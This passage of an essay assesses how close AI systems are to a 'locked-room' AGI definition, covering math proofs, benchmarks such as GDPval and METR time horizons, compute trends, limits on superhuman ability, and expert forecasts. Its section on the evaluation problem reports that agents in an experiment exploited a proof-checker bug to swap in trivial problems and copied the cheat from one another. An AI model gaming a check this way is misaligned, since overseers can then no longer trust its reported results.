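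Cost is not much of an obstacle. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the Navier-Stokes effort at several million dollars. The definition allows an AI to cost up to five times as much as the human work. If the effort cost $5 million and a mathematician costs $200,000 a year, it meets that limit as long as the work would have taken one mathematician at least five years. People had already spent far more time than that without success.

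The larger doubt is whether the systems can do the rest of a mathematician's job, which includes explaining proofs. They have done this badly so far. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards that proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered throughout. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof of the Euler result the most horrendous proof they had ever read. Alpöge published only code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

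Writing a readable paper is a locked-room task that most professional mathematicians can do. The same kind of system can therefore be better than every human at finding a proof but worse than the median professional mathematician at writing it up, at least when no one has asked it to revise.

### Choosing experiments

Outside mathematics, the best comparison between AI and human experts comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments compared with 24 human experts, using eight open-ended research tasks. The expert or the model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for both, so typing more slowly did not put the experts at a disadvantage.

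Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much experimental computing power to get equally far.

The percentile this represents depends on how many people attempted each task. On average, the best of n people drawn at random is at the n/(n + 1) point of their population, which is the 96th percentile for 24 people but only the 75th for three. Because the result is an average over eight tasks, the person may also have won on one or two of them. Even so, this is unusually strong evidence about one part of a researcher's work, because the comparison was with the best attempt rather than the typical one.

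### Finished work for clients and employers

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and their own finished versions. Other people from the same occupation compared each version with a model's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model's work was as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, and newer models have since scored higher.

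A win rate can rule out some levels of performance, although it is not a percentile. A system whose work was always exactly at the 90th percentile would beat a randomly chosen professional 90% of the time. A consistent system that passed 90% of tasks, by reaching at least that level on each, would therefore win at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all comparisons, even if it lost every comparison on the tasks it failed. GPT-5.2 won less than 81%, so on this reckoning it did not pass 90% of tasks. A higher score would not prove that a system did, because one at the 85th percentile on every task would win 85% of comparisons without passing any task. Graders' mistakes also pull every win rate towards 50%, so a system could be somewhat better than its score.

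Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent's work was acceptable when judged against the paid professional's on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety has since reported a significant increase in that rate.

These two benchmarks gave 47.6% and 2.5% within about two months, so the models can't have changed much, but the tasks were different. A GDPval task comes with a precise request and the files needed to do it. The freelance projects average more than 25 hours of professional work, and many involve animation, audio or architecture, which require a system to judge how something looks or sounds. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence about text-only work than about freelance work as a whole. But the gap also shows that results on short, well-specified tasks can be far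 from results on complete projects.

### Time horizons

METR measures something else, the length of task that a model can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A simple version of such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

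where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success declines, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. By February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error because the test contained few tasks that long.

A model with a ten-hour horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with ten hours of work. Suppose h is ten hours and the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, which makes k about 0.86. On this curve, it would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks and about 8% of tasks that take a person 160 hours, roughly a working month. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

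The human times measure only how difficult the tasks are, not how often people would succeed or how good their work would be, so a time horizon can't be converted into a percentile. People also fail at long tasks, and most professionals might succeed less than half the time on a very hard one.

Some recent projects are much longer than METR's early tasks. Genewein and colleagues list one in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day. In another, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. No team of people could plausibly match that speed. But neither project had a human comparison group, and a translated program is unusually easy to check because it should behave just like the original.

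### Where systems fall short

OpenAI's figures for its own research are less impressive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a post the company published in November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

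OpenAI measured these success rates without giving the same tasks to a sample of researchers. But a person at the 90th percentile of the profession would surely finish more than 46% of their own half-day tasks, and far more than one in four in any large part of the job. Cost is probably not the main problem. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so the AI would stay within the limit of five times the human cost if it did work worth at least $480 a day, which is less than most people in that position are paid.

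Judging research ideas without testing them has been harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model was about two standard errors above guessing and more than three below the human estimate. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

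The near-chance score on TASTE looks inconsistent with TasteVal, where a model chose experiments better than the experts did. Feedback probably explains the difference. In TasteVal, the model saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it could recover from a poor choice, whereas in TASTE it had to judge a proposal from the description alone. TASTE also marks a model wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks. But that can't explain much of a score near chance, since a good judge should agree with the experts on the clear cases.

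ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, shows how quickly models can improve on a weakness. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

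The adapted score is more relevant here because the definition covers the whole system, not just the model. This would not hold if the software contained hints about the environments. Neither score shows that a system is in the top tenth, since ordinary people can also solve these environments. The environments are also coloured grids that people take in at a glance, so this is not purely a test of text.

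### Why scores can overstate ability at work

An essay from early 2025, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, argues that benchmarks measure what is easy to measure. It quotes Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. The essay's example is planning a child's summer, which involves finding out what the child enjoys, fitting camps around the schedules of friends and relatives, and deciding whom to chase for an answer and when. The models it describes are out of date, but the two kinds of task still differ. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact, fixed statement, while a parent may not know what they want until they see a plan they dislike.

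Developers also choose which tasks to attempt and which results to publish. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and several others, then moved them to the one that looked most promising. Readers can't tell from this one success how often the system would solve a problem that somebody else picked. The 372 results from October have the same limitation unless readers know how many problems the agents tried.

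Contamination is another cause of inflated scores. If a test question or its answer was in the training data, a model can do well by remembering it. Open problems are a good safeguard, because no one could have posted a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, for a model to memorise. The safeguard is weaker when people are close to an answer and are working on it with products from the company that makes the model, so the argument over Navier-Stokes raises the question of contamination as well as manners.

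Small errors matter more in longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes would score about 90% on a benchmark of ten-step tasks, but it would have only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). People make mistakes at least as often on many kinds of work, but they usually notice that something has gone wrong.

### Why they can understate it

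Repeated attempts can have the opposite effect. Suppose a system solves a problem only 10% of the time, but a program can recognise a correct answer. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, while a benchmark that allows one attempt would record 10%. Repeated attempts help to explain how systems that are unreliable on an ordinary afternoon's work can prove famous theorems, since Lean rejects every failed proof. The definition permits many drafts within the cost limit, so one-attempt scores are too low in fields where checking answers costs little.

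A poor test setup also lowers scores, as the gap of about 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 shows. At work, missing information can also make agents perform worse. The 2025 essay compares an agent to a personal assistant on the first day, who can't help much before learning the employer's preferences. Some of OpenAI's failed research tasks may have depended on things that a human colleague would have known but nobody had written down. The definition requires both sides to get the same written material, so a fair test would give the person no more background than the agent.

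Public benchmark scores in late 2026 also understate what AI systems can do, because the best systems have not been released. OpenAI described the model that solved Navier-Stokes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. PSI's proof came from an unreleased model too.

### How much of the definition is met

AI systems have met the definition's standard on some tasks. They are well past the 90th percentile of professionals at proving theorems, and probably also at choosing machine-learning experiments when they can see the results.

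AI systems have not met the standard in every field, and falling short in one is enough to fail. In AI research, the 46% success rate on half-day tasks is strong evidence that systems pass fewer than 90% of the tasks. Even in mathematics, systems would have to pass at explaining proofs, refereeing papers and advising students as well as proving theorems, since a mathematician can do all of these in writing. Their record on explaining proofs is poor, and there are no comparable measurements for refereeing or advising.

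For most other work, nobody knows how AI compares with a 90th-percentile professional. GDPval covers 44 of nearly 1,000 occupations, and it compares a model with one professional at a time instead of finding the 90th-percentile score. A direct test would have at least several dozen people in each profession do the same tasks, without AI, under the same time limit. It would need to include projects that last for months, which would be expensive, and people who now work with AI would have to work without it. This gets harder to arrange each year, particularly in programming, where there may soon be few professionals who still regularly work without AI.

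## Whether human ability is the limit

AI systems now prove theorems better than people do. Their weaker abilities may follow past the human level, or human ability may be a ceiling in most fields. The case against a ceiling has five premises:

1. Evolution did not bring human thinking to the best that physics allows.
2. Digital systems have advantages that grow as hardware improves.
3. In many fields, machines have passed through the human range without stopping in it.
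4. Training can produce skill that is absent from human examples.
5. Computing power and the other inputs to AI keep growing.

AI much more capable than humans is plausible only if performance above the human level is possible, people can find a way to train a machine to reach it, and they have enough computing power to do so.

### What limits a human expert

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from research on human expertise. Experts seldom compare every option, because they have built up mental representations that let them recognize what matters in a situation and what usually happens next. In one case, a fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than the lieutenant expected, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why, a decision he first attributed to extrasensory perception.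 The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know about.

People build these representations through practice and feedback, and a lifetime limits how much they can get of both. Four hours of practice every day for 40 years comes to about 58,000 hours. A machine could train on records of a million fires, far more than any firefighter could attend, if those records included the heat and the noise.

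The brain also has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so 20 watts could in theory power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Very rough estimates of the brain's processing commonly range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the brain would be well below that limit on erasures.

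A machine doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to outperform it. Even if hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have found a design too efficient for engineers to improve on, a machine can use far more power. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. People also differ widely in ability, so a typical brain is not at the limit of what brains can do, and it would be a coincidence if the most able person alive had reached that limit.

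### Speed, memory and copies

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Current models can take in several books in seconds |
| Faster processing | More hardware can speed up one line of reasoning or run many at once |
| Larger memory | Current models have already memorised large parts of the internet |
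| No fixed hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Exact copying | Users can start, pause and restore copies with everything the original had learned |
| Shared experience | One copy can learn from what happened to another |

The ability to copy AI systems would be enough to change most professions. A law firm can't copy its best lawyer, and training another takyears and may not produce one as good.

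Copies of a model can share experience more fully than colleagues who tell each other what they have learned. Suppose a thousand copies each work on a different case. Software calculates how each copy's weights should change based on its case, averages the thousand changes, and applies the average to every copy. Each copy then benefits somewhat from all thousand cases. This works less well when the copies learn to make decisions from records of what someone else did, because the records may leave out what that person knew at the time.

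These advantages increase with better hardware. People benefit from faster computers too, but their own reading and thinking do not speed up.

One objection is that speed and memory may only produce more of the same kind of thinking. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They give the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. Such a model would have no calculus or any idea of electromagnetism, so it seems very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests one reason that machines might be unable to form new concepts. People can communicate only slowly, which forces them to compress what they know into abstractions,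 and a machine that exchanges data quickly is under less pressure to do so.

The general relativity example is weaker than it looks, because no individual in 1650 could have worked out the theory either. That took many people with telescopes and clocks more than two centuries. A fair comparison would let the machine make observations and build on its results for just as long. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle whether a machine can invent new concepts, since they may have needed only existing ones. But existing concepts are enough for most locked-room tasks; an accountant, for example, can be the best in the country without inventing any.

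Genewein and colleagues also point out that a barrier for each system might not be a barrier for a large group. Millions of fast, well-organised copies could outperform any human organisation even if no single copy was smarter than a person.

### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, has dated when machines passed through the range of human ability in several fields. If human ability were a natural limit, machines should have tended to stop improving once they reached it.

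Programs took longest to cross the human range in chess. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), they reached beginner level in 1957 at the latest, and the best program's rating passed the best person's in 2006. The 1957 date depends on a chart with no stated source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives an interval of more than 30 years for Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for draughts (checkers). The end date for draughts favours the machine, because Chinook had only drawn six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, when he withdrew through illness.

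AI crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people had a median score of 81%, and the better of two trained people scored about 95%. Programs passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015.

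| Field | Part of the human range | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best person | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to about the best person | About 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best person | Before 1987–2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | Not given | About 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Above average to unbeatable | 1997–2015 | 18 |
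| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The StarCraft interval also comes from AI Impacts, and the poker interval from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

Whether progress looks fast or slow can depend on which of these intervals is measured. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion within six months. Before that, they had spent decades improving from beginner level. Only the top of the range matters for a threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, and Go programs crossed that part quickly.

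Chess programs kept improving after 2006. That year's best program was rated 2,902 on the Swedish list that AI Impacts used, and the best in July 2020 was rated 3,558. By the chess rating formula, the later program would score about 98% against the earlier one. In draughts, the limit on progress was perfect play, not human ability. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

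This sample is biased because it includes only fields in which machines passed people and leaves out every field in which they got stuck. Most of the included fields are also games with fixed rules and a clear winner. The intervals therefore can't show that machines will pass people at everything. They do count against the idea that the human level is itself a barrier, because programs of very different designs passed it.

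### Learning more than people wrote down

Unlike most chess programs, language models begin by learning to predict human writing, so they might seem unable to surpass the writers.

Even a model trained only to imitate people can do somewhat better than they do. Suppose three doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right 78% of the time, so a model that learned to give the majority's answer would beat all three. Real doctors share many of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A researcher can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model that predicts the next words of the report has to anticipate the result.

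To go much further, a system needs to learn from something other than human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind revealed in 2017, did this by playing against itself:

1. Its neural network began with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability to each legal move and estimated the chance of winning.
2. Before each move, the program searched ahead, spending most of its effort on the moves that looked promising. The search often found a better move than the network's first choice.
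3. The program played both sides of a game in this way, and the rules of Go determined the winner.
4. An algorithm adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to who had actually won.
5. The program repeated the process with the improved network, which made the next search better.

If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search favoured it strongly, training might raise that probability to 60% without anyone having to know that the move was good. The next search could then start from that result and look further ahead. According to Grace, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the top-ranked human player five months earlier.

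Reinforcement learning on checkable problems does something similar for language models. Suppose a model solves one kind of mathematics problem only 2% of the time. In 1,000 attempts it produces about 20 correct answers, which a program can pick out. Training on the results makes the reasoning that led to those answers more likely. Once the model solves such problems half the time, it may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and it can learn from those successes too. But if it never solves a problem, training has no success to reinforce.

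Perhaps this kind of training only brings out what a model has already learned by imitation. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes it roughly this way, with pretraining supplying knowledge and later training helping the model access it. Either way, the gain can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. And AlphaGo Zero started with no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, so its training had none to bring out.

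The more serious difficulty is that no reliable check exists for many tasks, such as writing a business plan. If people or other models judge the attempts instead, training rewards whatever the judge rates highly, including mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and think it could stall progress.

AI agents can cheat even in mathematics. In one reported experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied this. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

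People have the same difficulty in fields with poor feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters as experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists as experts who perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right.

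A machine could also stop improving in the second group of professions. But because people do badly in them, it might still beat most people, especially if it could learn from thousands of old cases whose outcomes are now known. In such fields, the lack of a check probably limits how far a system can surpass people more than whether it can surpass them at all.

### Elevenfold a year

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth as

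1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. These factors multiply because 2.5 times the money buys 3.75 times the computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective.

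They round the total down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. At 2.5 times a year, spending would grow about 9,500-fold in ten years. A company that spent $10 billion this year would then be spending about $95 trillion a year, which is most of the world's current economic output. If spending stopped growing, the yearly growth factor for effective compute would fall to 4.5, and effective compute would grow about 3.4 million-fold in ten years instead.

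The figure for algorithms has fairly good support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 to 4 times a year.

A direct test found a smaller gain in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Small models may understate the total, because some improvements help only large models. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3, effective compute would still grow about sevenfold a year.

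### Falling prices

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average factor of 13 a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. In its data, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

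At that average rate, the cost of a system that started at 500 times that of a professional would fall to five times, the locked-room definition's limit, in under two years. But the price data cover abilities that AI systems have already achieved. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much recent progress on difficult benchmarks had depended on more expensive models. Cheaper computing makes more attempts affordable, but extra attempts help mainly where a good answer is easy to recognise.

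### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions, and researchers usually measure it on text the model did not see in training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

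In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise this to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%.

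The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggest a slowdown. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of the remaining loss above some floor. If that share is 10% and the loss above the floor starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases remove 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Steady growth in computing power should therefore bring smaller improvements each year, so something else must have changed in 2026.

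OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's two slopes give an average fall of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, which may be a better guide to the long-run trend than either slope.

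The measurement also has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no matching break in two other capability indices and suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures, but the speed-up began earlier, when developers introduced reasoning models.

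Loss can't show how far a model is from human ability, either. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that nobody knows how much loss would remain even for a perfect predictor. The record is good evidence that pretraining was still improving in late 2026, but weaker evidence for a lasting acceleration.

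### What could slow progress

Two of the objections so far are that machines can't form new concepts and that nobody can check their work well enough to train them. Either problem could limit how capable machines become, at least in some fields. Diminishing returns, scarce data and slow experiments mostly affect how long it would take to get far above the human level, though any of them could stop progress if severe enough.

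Progress can be steady despite diminishing returns if the inputs grow fast enough. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability rises by one step a year. If spending stopped growing and effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, each step would take about a year and a half.

Research also tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the research, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be possible to run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months.

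The extra researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Davidson thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views, but that a shortage could still matter later. Some improvements also work only in large models, so researchers can't find or use them without larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson concludes this effect is real but probably small.

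Scarce data is a more immediate concern. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can write more, but repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. Developers can instead use extra computing power to find better answers than the model would normally give, then train the next model on those, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its searches. This works best where there is a way to tell which answers are better, so a shortage of text would probably limit progress in legal advice more than in mathematics.

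Experiments in the physical world take as long as they take. If a share w of a project is waiting and the thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. When waiting takes up 20% of the time, thinking 100 times as fast makes the project only 4.8 times as fast, and no amount of speed can bring this above five. A more capable researcher might need fewer experiments, run more of them at once, or replace some with simulations. But a drug trial that follows patients for five years will still take five years. This limits what a machine can discover by a given date, but a person has to wait as well.

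### What nobody can predict

Some systems are so unpredictable that intelligence may be of limited use, an argument Sotala attributes to Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence. Small errors in a weather forecast, for example, grow until they make it useless. If the errors double every two days, a machine with measurements a thousand times as accurate could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Economies and societies may be similarly hard to forecast.

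This objection does rule out strongly superhuman ability at certain tasks. Nobody can predict a fair coin much better than anyone else, and long-range forecasting may be partly like that. But, as Sotala replies, a limit can exist without people being close to it. Success also doesn't always require accurate prediction. No one can know the next card in poker, yet *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes how the program Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. It chose better bets under the same uncertainty.

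### Tools and institutions

Another view is that human power comes mostly from tools and institutions, and less from individual brains. People have gone from stone axes to spacecraft, though their brains have changed little since the Stone Age. Genewein and colleagues agree that in recent history, culture and the division of labour have done far more than genes to increase what people can do. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. On this view, a brilliant machine working alone might achieve no more than a brilliant person without a society.

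But AI systems can also build on the work of human society. They learn from much of what people have written, use their software, and can leave papers and programs for later systems to build on. They can also divide up work, although today's groups of agents seem to gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. If culture and cooperation are the main sources of human power, the most likely route to a strongly superhuman system may be a large organisation of AI systems.

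Machines can't copy the authority and trust that institutions have. A system might design a better drug than any chemist could, but it would still need a factory to make the drug, a regulator to approve it and patients willing to take it. These requirements would limit the system's effects on the world even if its ability were far above any person's.

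## When forecasters expect such a system, and how the definition moves the date

The published forecast closest to the locked-room definition puts such a system near the middle of the century. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AGI is before 2100 and, if it does come, in which year. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, whose median answers were 80% and 2047.

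All these years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, someone with the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the Institute calculated each median separately and perhaps no single expert gave all these answers.

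The Institute's definition of AGI is much like the repaired locked-room definition, with the same percentile and cost limit, but two differences mean it will probably be met later. AGI has to be commercially available, so a stronger model that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count. It also has to do non-physical work that needs sight or speech, such as designing a poster or taking a customer's call.

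### Asking what a panel will say

The Institute asked when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. Anyone can check the answer by polling the panel, whereas people may never agree on when AGI first existed. But a forecast then depends both on when the forecaster expects AGI and on how well they think the panel will recognise it.

The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows for an earlier question about whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. The chance that the panel will say "rapid" is then

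0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

which is well above the forecaster's own 23%. For likely events, the effect goes the other way. With the same opinion of the panel, someone 85% sure that AGI will exist by 2100 should answer about 80%.

The earlier question was also confusing because it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description of progress. The Institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after titotal and another critic objected. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion by asking for a probability.

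Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, defended the general approach by arguing that a stubborn expert, who might call progress rapid whatever happened, could still usefully forecast what the other experts will say. This is a good reason to include such questions, but asking the direct question as well, as titotal recommends, would help to date AGI.

Panelists would probably not agree that such a system exists until some time after it is built. They would need evidence about every mainly non-physical occupation, and hardly anyone has run the necessary comparisons with professionals. They could also agree too early, if a system that was brilliant in a few fields impressed them. Late agreement seems more likely, but nobody has measured how long the delay would be.

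### Every task or every occupation

A larger survey shows how far wording can move a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

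These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task would also be better at every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years, so the gap was not limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about occupations first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs.

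The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Half the researchers named the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half estimated the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years (roughly 2040), and the second group's after 34 years (roughly 2057).

Both definitions include physical work, so both are harder to meet than the locked-room definition. In the survey, the median researcher also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. So even people who expected human-level machines fairly soon were much less sure that strongly superhuman ones would quickly follow.

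The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a newer edition from 2024, which includes a forecast that is already out of date. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054.

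Who answers a survey can affect the forecast date as much as how the question is worded. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an earlier group of volunteers gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Most people who volunteer for such a survey already follow AI closely, and many probably follow it because they expect it to advance quickly.

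### Forecasts that have come due

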